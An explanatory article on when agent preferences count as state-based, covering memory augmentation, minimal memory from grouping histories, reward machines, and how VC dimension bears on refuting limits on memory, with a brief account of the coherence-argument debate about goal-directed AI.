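# Limits on Memory and Complexity as a Test of Whether a Preference Is About States

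## Why can any preference be turned into a preference over states?

Theories of choice describe an agent by its preferences, so they have to specify what those preferences are about. Preferences may be about the state of the world at a moment, such as how much money is in an account or where a robot stands, or about the whole course of events, including how the present came about. Someone who returns a book because she promised to has a preference about the course of events, since the world might look exactly the same today if she had never promised.

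Anyone can restate a preference about the past as a preference about the present by adding a record of the past to the description of the present. Every agent then counts as caring only about states, so saying this of an agent no longer distinguishes it from others. One proposed fix limits how large or complicated the record may be.

### Histories, states and memory

A *history* is the finite sequence of states, actions and events up to a given moment. The *base state* is the description of the present that the analyst starts with, before adding any memory. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after each history. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, giving better outcomes higher numbers. An agent maximizes *expected utility* when it picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn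 from numerical rewards, the utility of a course of events is usually the sum of the rewards at each step, with later rewards often counting for less.

A preference is *state-based*, or Markov, if its ranking of possible futures depends on the past only through the present state. This means that after any two histories ending in the same state, the agent must rank every pair of possible futures the same way. If it ranks some pair differently, the two histories are *distinguishable* and the preference is not state-based.

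*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Suppose the base state records only the positions of the robot, the patient and the pills. At noon, the robot should hand over a pill if the last dose was at four in the morning, but not if it was at eleven. Both histories can end in the same base state, so the preference is not state-based. The standard remedy is *augmentation*, in which the analyst adds a memory variable to the base state so that the two together record the relevant past. The variable's possible values are its *memory states*.

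### The rewriting, step by step

A smaller example from Thiébaux and colleagues shows how this works. It has two base states, s0, where some condition p is false, and s1, where p is true. From s0 the agent can try either of two actions, which lead to s1 with probability 0.1 and 0.5. From s1 it can stay or go back. The agent earns a reward only the first time p is true.

The base state alone does not determine the reward, because an agent in s1 may be there for the first time or the tenth. Adding one bit that records whether p was true at any earlier step gives four enlarged states: (s0, no), (s1, no), (s0, yes) and (s1, yes). Only (s1, no) now earns the reward. The agent starts in (s0, no), spends a single step in (s1, no) if it ever gets there, and then moves between the two "yes" states. The probabilities of moving between base states do not change, and Thiébaux and colleagues show that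 each policy for the enlarged problem corresponds to a policy for the original with the same expected reward.

One bit happens to be enough for this preference. For an arbitrary preference there is a memory that always suffices, namely the history itself:

1. Let the enlarged state x at each moment be the whole history h so far.
2. When the agent takes action a and base state s follows, append a and s to x. The present enlarged state and the action therefore fix the probabilities of the next enlarged state.
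3. If the original reward was some function R of the history, however intricate, set R′(x) = R(h). R′ is a function of the present enlarged state, and it gives the same reward as R at every step.

The same move works for a utility function over complete courses of events, and it cannot fail. The test for state-based preferences compares different histories that end in the same state. Once the state is defined as the whole history, no two different histories end in the same state, so no preference can fail the test.

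The rewriting makes the state space larger. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) puts the complexity of expanding the state to histories of length H at up to the order of (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of base states and actions. In the two-state example, there are 2^20 possible state sequences over twenty steps, about a million, even ignoring actions. Adding the single bit instead gives four enlarged states, however long the process runs.

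That gap is a reason to measure how much memory a preference needs, and one way is to count memory states. A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and moves between its states by a fixed rule. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses these machines as the added memory. One automaton per rewarded pattern of events tracks the history, and the agent receives the reward when that automaton reaches a final state. The bit in the example above is an automaton with two states. The *minimal memory* of a preference, relative to a given base state, is the smallest number of memory states that makes the preference state-based.

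The other measure is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A one-line program can print a million alternating lefts and rights, so that sequence has a short description, but the results of a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits. Description length is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

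The two measures can give very different results. *Consistent Aggregation* considers an agent that serves several objectives which discount the future at different rates. This agent can store one number per objective instead of the whole history, and at each step multiply that number by the ratio of the objective's discount factor to the aggregate's. This rule can be written in one line, but if the ratio is constant and differs from 1, the number never takes the same value twice, so no finite automaton can track it exactly.

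### What a fixed description excludes

The term "state-based" still has content when the analyst fixes the states in advance. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories, which are complete courses of events. For each, it proves that some environment has a task that no state-based reward can express.

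A state-based reward cannot express the task "always go in the same direction", from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). Under such a reward, the best actions depend only on the present state, so each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those sets. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then every state's optimal set contains both north and east. A policy that goes north in some states and east in others is then optimal too, even though it breaks the rule. The analyst can fix this by adding a memory variable that holds the first direction taken and rewarding moves that match it.

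So every preference is state-based relative to some description of the state, even if it is not state-based relative to a given set of base states.

### Behaviour that maximizes something

The rewriting starts from a preference that somebody has already written down. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used a construction that starts from behaviour alone. Take any policy whatever. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step and an agent that departs from it collects less, so the policy maximizes U. (One detail needs care. If some actions end the run early, an agent might gain by departing once in order to keep collecting. Setting U to 0 for good after the first departure removes that incentive.)

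*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar argument to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its users intend, and suppose the system receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. If H is not empty, this reward function produces the intended behaviour. The paper immediately raises a concern about complexity, because a reward model might lack the capacity to represent this function or might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

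Shah's best-known illustration is a robot that does nothing but twitch. In Grace's (2021) retelling, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the robot can count as wanting to make the right twitch after each exact history of the world, regardless of what follows. Its utility function depends on the history, but if we treat the history, including the latest twitch, as the state, the robot has a preference over states. The same goes for things that nobody would call agents. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

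A claim that fits every behaviour predicts none, and a count makes this concrete. Suppose the robot can twitch left or right, and an observer watches ten twitches. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. The claim that the robot maximizes some utility function over histories is compatible with all 1,024, so the observer learns nothing from it about the next twitch and could never find it mistaken. Its *empirical content*, the set of possible observations that it rules out, is empty. Compare an analyst who commits to a single unchanging base state with no clock and no memory, and who also assumes that the robot is never indifferent between left and right. This robot has to make the same twitch every time. Two sequences survive and 1,022 would refute the claim. (The assumption about indifference matters, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may do anything.)

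### Why the point matters for AI

Shah was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who argues that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. Inconsistent choices waste things the agent values, and strong optimization removes waste that is easy to spot, so the agent looks to human observers as if it maximizes expected utility. Many people then infer that capable AI systems will pursue goals and gather resources in dangerous ways. Shah replies that the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility, so the conclusion that such systems will be dangerous needs a further premise about what they care about.

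Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, attributed the problem to an ambiguity in what counts as an outcome. An outcome may be a *world-state*, a snapshot of the universe at an instant, or a *world-trajectory*, the universe's whole history. In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states and the traveller could have stayed put, the choices are inconsistent, because each leg implies that the next city is worth at least $50 more than the last, and San Francisco would have to be worth at least $150 more than itself. If outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may just like going round in a circle, and any set of choices can likewise be explained as a preference over trajectories.

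Ngo raises two difficulties with defining preferences over states, which would otherwise seem the better option for anyone who wants predictions. One is that this excludes preferences that seem reasonable, such as the wish to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment with enough information to tell whether the wish has come true, because the records of earlier readers may be gone. An analyst can still add a memory variable that tracks the unbroken run of readers, but that variable may not correspond to anything in the world at that time.

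The other difficulty is that the traveller never quite returns to the same state. She is older, perhaps sunburned, and she remembers the trip. If the description of the state is fine enough to include such things, the circle disappears, and choices between states become as impossible to fault as choices between trajectories. In effect the world has carried out the augmentation without any help from the analyst. Ngo's conclusion was that talk of coherence has content only relative to the features of outcomes that humans consider important, and that Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness is more honest about this. (He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, while standing by the broad thrust.)

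Grace replies that the original argument survives Shah's point, because coherence can make some behaviours more probable without ruling any out. An agent whose internal preferences conflict has an incentive to revise them, Grace argues, whatever its behaviour looks like from outside. Elliott Thornley criticizes the original argument on different grounds. He denies that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse, by their own preferences, than others they could have chosen.

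### Limiting the memory

The repair still allows the rewriting but limits how much of it an analyst may use. In one version, a preference counts as state-based only if an augmentation with at most k memory states is enough. In another, the augmentation must have a description of at most k bits. The twitching robot with the whole history as its state would then no longer qualify automatically. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* considers a similar idea. Every policy is optimal for some reward function over states and actions, so one might call a policy coherent only if it is optimal for a simple reward function.

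For this to work, a limit has to yield refutable claims. Given k, there must be observable choices that no preference within the limit would produce. The limit must also be non-arbitrary, and a limit that yields refutable claims could easily fail this requirement. A limit of ten memory states might exclude many behaviours even if there were no reason to choose ten over eleven. The number of memory states a preference needs also depends on the analyst's choice of base state. In the example with the conditions p false and p true, the preference for a first achievement needs two memory states. If the base state already recorded whether p had ever been true before, the same preference would need only one, which means no added memory.

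## What is the smallest memory that makes a preference state-based?

Before limiting the memory that an analyst may add, it helps to know how much a given preference needs. An analyst can find this by grouping the agent's possible histories so that two histories are in the same group if the agent wants the same things after both. The number of groups, adjusted for what the base state already records, is the number of memory states needed.

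A courier robot brings coffee to an office. It prefers to deliver a cup when a request is pending, meaning that someone has asked for coffee and not yet received it. Otherwise it prefers not to deliver one. Each wanted delivery scores 1 point and each unwanted delivery scores −1. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove use much the same case in *Rewarding Behaviors* to introduce rewards that depend on the past.

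Suppose the base state records where the robot is, whether it is carrying coffee, and whether someone is asking for coffee now. At half past nine the robot is in the corridor with a full cup, and nobody is asking. It should deliver the cup if someone who asked at nine is still waiting, but not if it already served that person at ten past nine. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, explain that a learning agent with only such a base state may learn to make coffee all the time or never, regardless of whether anyone has asked, depending on how often people ask and the cost of making coffee.

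### Sorting histories into groups

Two histories are *equivalent* if they end in the same base state and the agent ranks all possible futures the same way after each. A future is any sequence of actions and base states that could come next, or a gamble over such sequences.

When the courier is in the corridor with a cup and nobody is asking, its histories fall into two groups, those with a pending request and those without. Nothing else about the morning matters, including how many cups it has delivered or how long the person has been waiting. When someone is asking at that moment there is only one group, because a request is pending whatever happened before. (In this version, a second request adds nothing while one is already pending.)

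The groups are useful as memory only if the robot can update them without looking back at the full history. The following proof shows that it can. Let h and h′ be equivalent histories, and suppose both are followed by the same event e, which is an action followed by a new base state. Let x and y be any two futures that could follow.

1. After h and e, the robot ranks x above y exactly when, after h alone, it ranks "e then x" above "e then y".
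2. Since h and h′ are equivalent, the robot ranks "e then x" and "e then y" the same way after h′ as it does after h.
3. By the reasoning in step 1, its ranking of x and y after h′ and e matches its ranking of "e then x" and "e then y" after h′.

So the robot ranks x and y the same way after both extended histories. Since this holds for every x and y, the extended histories are equivalent too. The present group and the next event therefore determine the next group.

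Step 1 assumes that the robot doesn't change its mind merely because time has passed. This holds for any agent with a single fixed ranking of complete courses of events. Someone who plans in the morning to skip coffee at noon, but wants coffee when noon comes, violates the assumption. For such a person, two histories might be equivalent now and stop being equivalent once the same event follows both, so the groups of equivalent histories might not form a machine.

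### From groups to memory states

Computer scientists use the same construction for sets of strings. Two strings belong to the same group if, whatever ending you add to both, the resulting strings are either both in the set or both outside it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognize the set if and only if there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per group.

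With preferences, the analyst already has the base state, so the memory only has to separate groups that share a base state. Let n(s) be the number of groups among histories that end in base state s. If the rule for updating the memory can depend on the current base state, the action and the next base state, then the minimal memory is the largest value of n(s).

The memory must take at least n(s) different values at s. Suppose two histories end in s and belong to different groups. If the memory were in the same state after both, the base state and memory state together would also be the same, even though the agent's rankings differ. So each group needs its own memory value.

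That many memory values are also enough. We can number the groups at each base state s from 1 to n(s) and store only the number in memory. The base state and the number identify the current group. The current group, the action and the next base state determine the next group, and its number becomes the new memory value.

For the courier, n(s) is 1 where someone is asking and 2 in places like the corridor, so the minimal memory is 2 and one yes/no flag is enough. The flag turns to "yes" when the next base state contains a request. It turns to "no" when the robot delivers a cup and nobody asks at the same moment. Otherwise it stays the same.

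Under this scheme, a memory state has no fixed meaning. The value 1 could mean a pending request when the robot is in the corridor and no pending request when it is in the kitchen. The machine would work just as well, because its update rule can depend on which room the robot is in. So the preference and the base state together determine how many memory states are needed, but not how they are labelled.

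### How fast the number grows

Suppose ten people work in ten offices and the robot should bring coffee only to those who have asked. The analyst now needs a flag for each person, and ten flags have 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings. All of them are necessary, because if two histories differ over whether Ana's request is pending, taking Ana a cup is better than doing nothing after one history and worse after the other. Similarly, when an agent has several history-dependent rewards, Gaon and Brafman give each reward its own automaton and combine the base state with the states of all the automata.

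Small changes to the preference can greatly change the number of memory states needed. If the robot should also serve people in the order in which they asked, it needs a separate memory state for each possible queue. With at most one request per person, there are 9,864,101 possible queues. If instead everyone collects coffee from a shared counter, and the robot only needs to know how many cups it owes, up to ten, 11 memory states are enough.

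Without the maximum, any number of requests can pile up, and each delivery settles one of them. After a history with n requests pending, the robot would rather make n deliveries than n + 1, because the last one would be unwanted. If more than n requests are pending, it would rather make n + 1 than n. Each value of n therefore gives a different group, so there are infinitely many groups at the same base state, and no finite automaton can distinguish them all.

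Thiébaux and colleagues mention a similar case, a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. A machine that checks this has to store how far ahead one direction is, and the lead can be any size.

### Comparing histories with different pasts

Two pasts are equivalent in this sense if the agent ranks futures the same way after each. The agent never has to compare the pasts themselves, which makes a large difference to preferences about running totals.

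Suppose a robot wants as many points as possible. It ranks futures the same way after a history with 3 points as after one with 7, because the future that adds more points is better in both cases. Its minimal memory is therefore one state. Ranking finished histories against each other takes more memory, because a history with 7 points beats one with 3. A machine whose final state determines the value of the whole history needs a different state for each total, so it needs infinitely many states if the total has no limit.

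Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, work with whole histories in this stricter way. They start from a ranking of all finite sequences, including sequences with nothing in common, and look for the smallest automaton whose output gives each sequence its place. There are finitely many possible outputs, as there would be if each sequence had to be rated safe, risky, dangerous or fatal. Two sequences can share a state only if they have equal value now and still do whenever the same events follow both. An unlimited running total can't meet this condition with finitely many states, so even the courier with one flag would fail, because its score is such a total.

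The weaker equivalence is the relevant one for an agent deciding what to do, because the agent can't exchange its past for another. Before it starts, the agent compares complete courses of events, but these are all futures of the same starting point, so they create no extra groups. Comparing them still requires adding up their points, but the adding happens outside the memory.

Totals do take up memory when the agent cares about them in a less simple way. If the robot wants to finish with at least 10 points and is otherwise indifferent, it needs 11 memory states, one for each total from 0 to 9 and one for "10 or more".

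Suppose a robot's utility is the natural logarithm of one plus its final total. It always prefers more points, so one memory state is enough to rank futures whose outcomes are certain. Gambles require more memory. If the robot can choose between 2 points for sure and an even chance of 5 points or nothing, it takes the sure points when it has fewer than 3 already and gambles when it has more than 3. For any two totals, there are odds at which the robot would gamble with one total but not with the other, so it needs infinitely many memory states to rank futures that include gambles. Anyone who reports a minimal memory should therefore say which futures the agent is ranking.

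### Reward machines

Reinforcement learning researchers often write this kind of memory as a *reward machine*. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a finite automaton that outputs rewards. The machine has a finite set U of machine states, a starting state, and possibly some terminal states that end the task. One rule takes the current machine state and a label for what has just happened, and gives the next machine state. A second rule assigns each machine state an ordinary reward function, which gives a number for every combination of base state, action and next base state.

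Their running example is an office laid out as a grid, with coffee in some squares and fragile decorations in others. The machine starts in state u0 and moves to u1 when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it earns 1 point and the task ends. If it breaks a decoration at any stage, the task ends with no points. The same move into the office therefore earns a point in u1 and nothing in u0. The courier's machine also has two states, and deliveries are rewarded in one and penalized in the other.

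A reward machine with one state can express any ordinary state-based reward, because its single reward function can depend on the base state, the action and the next base state. With more states, it can express a reward that depends on the past, provided that the reward only distinguishes histories by finitely many regular expressions. These are patterns built from single events using sequence, choice and repetition, such as "a request, then any number of events other than a delivery". A reward machine cannot keep an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has reached a state (an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues), but it can count up to ten or track whether a count is odd or even.

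The number of states a reward machine needs depends partly on its labels, which usually name high-level events such as finding coffee. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that if the user can't supply such labels, the label can be the whole transition (the base state, the action and the next base state). The counting rule above requires whole-transition labels, and coarser labels can make a machine larger.

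Suppose the robot first works in a building where only coffee requests matter. It then goes through a one-way door, where all earlier requests lapse, into a building where only mail requests matter. People in both buildings keep asking for both. If the labels are whole transitions, two memory states are enough, because the same flag can stand for pending coffee in the first building and pending mail in the second. If the only labels are "coffee requested", "mail requested", "delivered" and "passed the door", the machine has no access to the robot's location, so it must also remember which building the robot is in and needs four states.

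The smallest machine for a given stream of rewards can also be larger than the minimal memory of the preference behind it, since different streams can produce the same ranking. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to speed up learning. Following a result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, they add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is a function of the state that they choose and γ is the discount factor. This leaves the best policies unchanged.

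Let Φ be 1 when the robot has gone through a certain door an odd number of times and 0 when the number is even. Over an infinite future, the discounted additions cancel except for a constant that the robot can't influence, so its ranking of futures stays the same. But a machine that outputs these additions has to track whether the number of trips is odd or even. If the original preference had a minimal memory of 1, the machine for the new rewards needs two states to express the same preference. The number of states in a reward machine that uses whole transitions as labels is therefore only an upper limit on the minimal memory.

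An agent also needs no memory beyond the machine's to act well. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) note in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* that when rewards are discounted, some optimal strategies depend only on the current base state and machine state. They also point out that models whose rewards and transitions depend on regular patterns in the past can express no more than finite state-based models, because they can always be translated into them.

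### Earlier work on minimal expansions

Bacchus and colleagues had already looked for the smallest suitable memory, because planning algorithms slow down as the number of states grows. They label each base state with a statement about the past. They define rewards with formulas in a logic that has operators such as "previously" and "since". In this logic, the courier's reward formula would be roughly "the robot is delivering now, and it has made no delivery since the last request".

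Their algorithm finds the labels by working backwards from the reward. One of their examples gives a reward whenever Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. There are four base states, one for each combination of P and Q, and any of them can follow any other. Every label has to record whether P was true one step ago, because that decides whether a reward is possible at the next step. Where Q is true, the label also has to record whether P was true two steps ago, because that decides whether the present state earns the reward. The two base states with Q false need two labels each and the two with Q true need four each, which makes 12 enlarged states.

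Grouping histories by how the agent ranks futures gives a smaller number. Whether P was true two steps ago affects only the reward for the present state, which the agent has already received. The next reward depends on P one step ago, and the one after that depends on P now, which the base state records. So each base state has two groups of histories, making eight combinations in all, and the minimal memory is 2. The difference arises because Bacchus and colleagues attach rewards to states, so each label has to show whether its state earns one. A machine that attaches rewards to transitions can give the reward as the agent enters the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that machines sometimes need fewer states when they output numbers on transitions rather than at states.

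If the first attempt at labelling produces more states than necessary, Bacchus and colleagues shrink the result with a variant of the standard method for minimizing finite automata, in time polynomial in the size of the unshrunk process. Some rewards need a large memory with any method. For example, rewarding every step that comes exactly n steps after P was true requires recording whether P was true at each of the previous n steps. This takes 2^n different labels, although the formula's length grows only in proportion to n.

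Thiébaux and colleagues later stated an exact test. An enlarged process is minimal if and only if the agent can reach every enlarged state, and no two of them have the same base state and the same rewards along every feasible continuation. Because only feasible continuations count, the minimal memory of a preference depends on what the environment allows as well as on what the agent wants. Suppose the courier's base state records that the only coffee machine has broken for good and that the robot's hands are empty. No delivery can happen again, so histories with and without a pending request no longer need different labels.

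Checking what is feasible can mean looking far ahead, which takes a lot of computation. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore also define *blind minimality*, which compares rewards along all continuations, whether or not they could happen. An algorithm can build a blind-minimal process one step at a time, but the process may keep track of requests long after the coffee machine has broken, and in some cases it is exponentially larger than the minimal one. Their experiments suggested that building the larger process often takes less computing time overall than finding the minimal one. They report that the experiments also revealed problems with a claim of minimality about one earlier method.

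The logic of Bacchus and colleagues limits which preferences can be expressed, but not according to how much memory they need. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that it can't express a reward for an even number of steps that all satisfy P. A very small automaton can check this by tracking whether P has held throughout and whether the count so far is odd or even. Yet the logic can express the reward that needs 2^n labels.

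### Why requiring a finite memory excludes so little

A natural first limit is that the memory be finite, which rules out the unlimited queue but very little else in practice.

If the course of events has a maximum length and only finitely many things can happen at each step, then there are finitely many histories. Remembering the whole history always suffices, and here it takes only finite memory, so every preference passes. Even the queue that was unlimited now has a maximum length, because people can make only finitely many requests before the end.

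Without a maximum length, discounting has nearly the same effect. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99², ... add up to 100, and those after the first n steps add up to 100 × 0.99^n. Since 0.99^459 is about 0.0099, the steps after step 459 together have less than 1% of the total weight.

A machine can approximate any reward function of the history, however complicated, by storing the complete history for 459 steps, giving the same rewards as the original function during those steps, and giving 0 at every step after that. For every possible history, the machine's total is less than 1 point below the original's on a scale of 0 to 100. An agent that maximizes the machine's total therefore also comes within 1 point of the best total possible under the original function. This works for the unlimited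 queue once its rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and for the agent with several discount rates, whose exact memory variable never takes the same value twice.

The approximation holds only for utility measured from the start. At step 460 the machine treats all futures as equally good, while the original agent may still care a lot about whether someone gets their coffee. So the machine does not reproduce the agent's ranking of futures after every history, and the unlimited queue still has no finite minimal memory in the exact sense. An observer who watches only the first few hundred steps, or who can measure the agent's utility only to within about 1%, would have trouble telling the machine from the agent.

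The machine is also extremely large. Even if only two things can happen at each step, storing 459 steps takes about 10^138 memory states, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Less patient agents need less memory, but even with a discount factor of 0.9, where 44 steps are enough for the same accuracy, the machine needs about 18 trillion states. Asking whether a preference can be approximated with finite memory is therefore much less informative than asking whether 2 memory states are enough, or 1,024.

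The argument doesn't apply to some preferences because they don't discount the future. Hahn and colleagues consider a robot that must keep visiting two laboratories forever. No finite stretch of its behaviour determines whether it will succeed, so cutting off the history after any fixed number of steps discards everything that matters. A small automaton can still track the task by noting each visit as it happens. Here too, the size of the memory depends on which distinctions between histories matter to the agent, and a preference about an endless future may need only a few.

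## Can observed choices refute the claim that a small memory is enough?

An observer can't see an agent's memory states, but the agent's choices can still show that a proposed memory is too small. The observer can refute the claim that n memory states are enough to make a preference state-based by finding n + 1 histories that end in the same base state and showing that every two of them are distinguishable. With only n memory states, at least two of these histories would have to share one, but distinguishable histories that end in the same base state can't share a memory state.

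To show that two histories are distinguishable, the observer offers the same two futures after each. If the agent picks one future after the first history and the other after the second, its ranking has changed. (As with the twitching robot, this assumes that the agent is not indifferent.)

### Three mornings with the courier

Suppose the courier robot serves two people, Ann and Bob, and should bring coffee only to someone who has asked and is still waiting. An observer watches three mornings. Each ends with the robot in the corridor, holding one full cup, while nobody is asking. Nobody asked earlier on the first morning, only Ann did on the second, and only Bob did on the third. The observer then offers the robot a choice between taking the cup to Ann and pouring it away, and another between taking it to Bob and pouring it away. Because there is only one cup, the observer has to restart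 the robot and repeat the morning before offering the second choice.

| Earlier that morning | Ann or pour away? | Bob or pour away? |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Pour away | Pour away |
| Ann asked | Ann | Pour away |
| Bob asked | Pour away | Bob |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so the three histories are pairwise distinguishable and two memory states are not enough. This argument works for any rule for updating the memory, so the observer doesn't need to know how the robot stores requests.

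Six choices with two options each can turn out in 2^6 = 64 ways. If one memory state is enough, all three rows must be the same, which leaves 4 possibilities and rules out 60. If two are enough, at least two rows must match, which leaves 40 and rules out 24. The claim that three are enough rules out nothing, because each morning can have its own memory state.

These six choices do not show that three memory states are enough. On a fourth morning, when both Ann and Bob have asked, the robot would rather take the cup to either of them than pour it away. This gives a fourth row that differs from the others, so the robot needs at least four memory states. Observed choices can therefore refute the claim that a given memory is large enough, but no finite number of them can prove it, because an untried history might require another state.

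Separating 11 distinguishable histories takes at least four questions and at most ten. At least four are needed because a question with two possible answers can at most double the number of groups. Ten are enough because, as long as two histories remain in the same group, the observer can ask a question that separates them, which adds at least one group. An observer who has found the right histories and questions can therefore refute the claim that ten memory states are enough with at most 11 × 10 = 110 choices.

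### Why the claim needs a limit

If the claim sets no limit on memory, observed choices cannot refute it. For any finite set of observed choices that some fixed ranking of complete courses of events could produce, an analyst can again build a machine that remembers the whole history. The machine has one memory state for each observed history and each earlier stage of it, and the analyst gives each state a ranking of futures that matches the agent's choices after that history.

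This machine fits the courier's six choices, and it would have fitted the other 63 possible outcomes equally well. It also does not predict what the robot will do after unobserved histories. If the observer adds a morning on which Ann asked twice, the analyst can add states to fit whatever the robot does.

### How many choices make refutation possible?

Even a claim with a limit can escape refutation if its supporter chooses the questions. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, describe a theorist who runs an experiment and a sceptical journal editor who judges it. The theorist can't tamper with the subject's choices but does decide which pairs of options to offer. If the theory can explain every possible set of answers to a questionnaire, an experiment that uses that questionnaire can't refute it.

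The *VC dimension* of a theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of choices a questionnaire can contain while the theory can still explain every possible set of answers. Any longer questionnaire has some possible set of answers that the theory can't explain. A theory with a small VC dimension is therefore easy to refute in the sense that any questionnaire with more than a few choices could refute it.

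Some theories have an infinite VC dimension, such as the theory that people have a complete and transitive ranking of their options. Complete means that they can compare any two options, and transitive means that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If no option appears in more than one question, any set of answers fits some such ranking, however many questions there are.

Basu and Echenique compare three more specific theories of how people choose under uncertainty. Their results depend on the number of states of the world (not memory states), which are the circumstances a person is unsure about, such as whether it will rain. The first theory is expected utility, with the person's own probabilities for these states. Its VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states, and with ten states, 11 choices are enough to make refutation possible.

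The other two theories allow for people who avoid bets with unknown odds, a behavior that a single probability distribution often can't explain. Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up the way probabilities do. With ten states of the world, its supporters can find harmless questionnaires until there are more than 250 choices, and with twenty states until there are more than 180,000. In the max-min theory, a person judges each option by whichever distribution in a set makes it look worst. With at least three states, this theory has infinite VC dimension. All these results assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, and the dimensions would be larger if the theories also allowed other attitudes to money.

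The result for max-min closely parallels limits on memory. A person's set of probability distributions can have any number of corners, much as an agent's memory can have any number of states. Basu and Echenique point out that limiting the number of corners makes the VC dimension finite. Without a limit, each theory can fit any answers to a suitable questionnaire, however long, and the limit removes some of that flexibility.

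### The VC dimension of finite automata

In *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimensions of finite automata with n states*, Ishigami and Tani (1994) calculated how fast the VC dimension of finite automata grows with the number of states. The automata read strings made from k different letters and answer yes or no to each. If an automaton modeled an agent's memory, a letter would be an event, a string would be a history, and the answer could be the agent's choice on one fixed question, such as whether to deliver the cup.

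For machines with at most n states and k letters, where k is at least two, the VC dimension is (k − 1 + o(1)) n log₂ n. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows with k fixed. With two letters, the formula is roughly n log₂ n, which is about 33 for ten states and about 9,966 for a thousand. The VC dimension grows slightly faster than the number of states because a larger machine has more possible next states after each event, as well as more states to label yes or no.

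The upper bound comes from counting machines. If a class of machines can produce every possible pattern of answers on d strings, it must contain at least 2^d machines that behave differently. The logarithm of the number of different behaviours is therefore an upper limit on the VC dimension. For a machine with n states, there are n possible starting states, 2^n ways to assign yes or no to the states, and n^(kn) ways to choose where each letter leads from each state. Ishigami and Tani show that this count includes every behaviour at least n! times, since renumbering the states doesn't change the machine's answers. That leaves at most 2^n × n^(kn) / (n − 1)! behaviours.

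This limit applies to machines of any size, and it shows why the formula can mislead for small ones. With two letters and ten states, the limit is 57, but the formula's leading term gives only 33. With a thousand states, the limit is about 12,400 and the leading term gives 9,966. The true value for ten states is at least 10, because a machine can step through ten states in a row and give any answer at each. An analyst who claims that ten states are enough may therefore be able to find a few dozen harmless observations, but no more than 57.

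A limit of ten states excludes much less if the analyst allows *nondeterministic* automata, in which the same letter can lead from one state to several others. Such a machine outputs yes if at least one possible route ends in a "yes" state. Ishigami and Tani show that the VC dimension of these machines with n states and k letters is between (k − 1)n² and kn² once n is large enough. With two letters and ten states, those bounds are 100 and 200. By contrast, deterministic machines with a one-letter alphabet have a VC dimension of about n.

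These results concern yes/no answers to strings, and preferences differ from such answers in two ways. First, preferences can involve more events. If each combination of base state, action and next base state is a separate letter, an ordinary office might have a hundred letters instead of two, which would raise the counting limit for ten states from 57 to 3,313.

The other difference is that an agent can face many different questions after each history. If there are infinitely many questions with no options in common, even the claim that one memory state is enough has infinite VC dimension. A supporter of the claim can ask each question once, all after the same history, and some ranking will fit the answers. A limit on memory restricts only how an agent's ranking may change from one history to another, so an observer who wants to test the limit has to repeat questions after different histories.

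### Choosing the observations

VC dimension is defined as if the supporter of a theory picks the questions. A critic would pick different ones and might need far fewer to refute the theory. The philosopher Karl Popper defined a measure better suited to the critic. His *dimension* of a theory is the number d such that no set of d observations can refute it but some set of d + 1 can.

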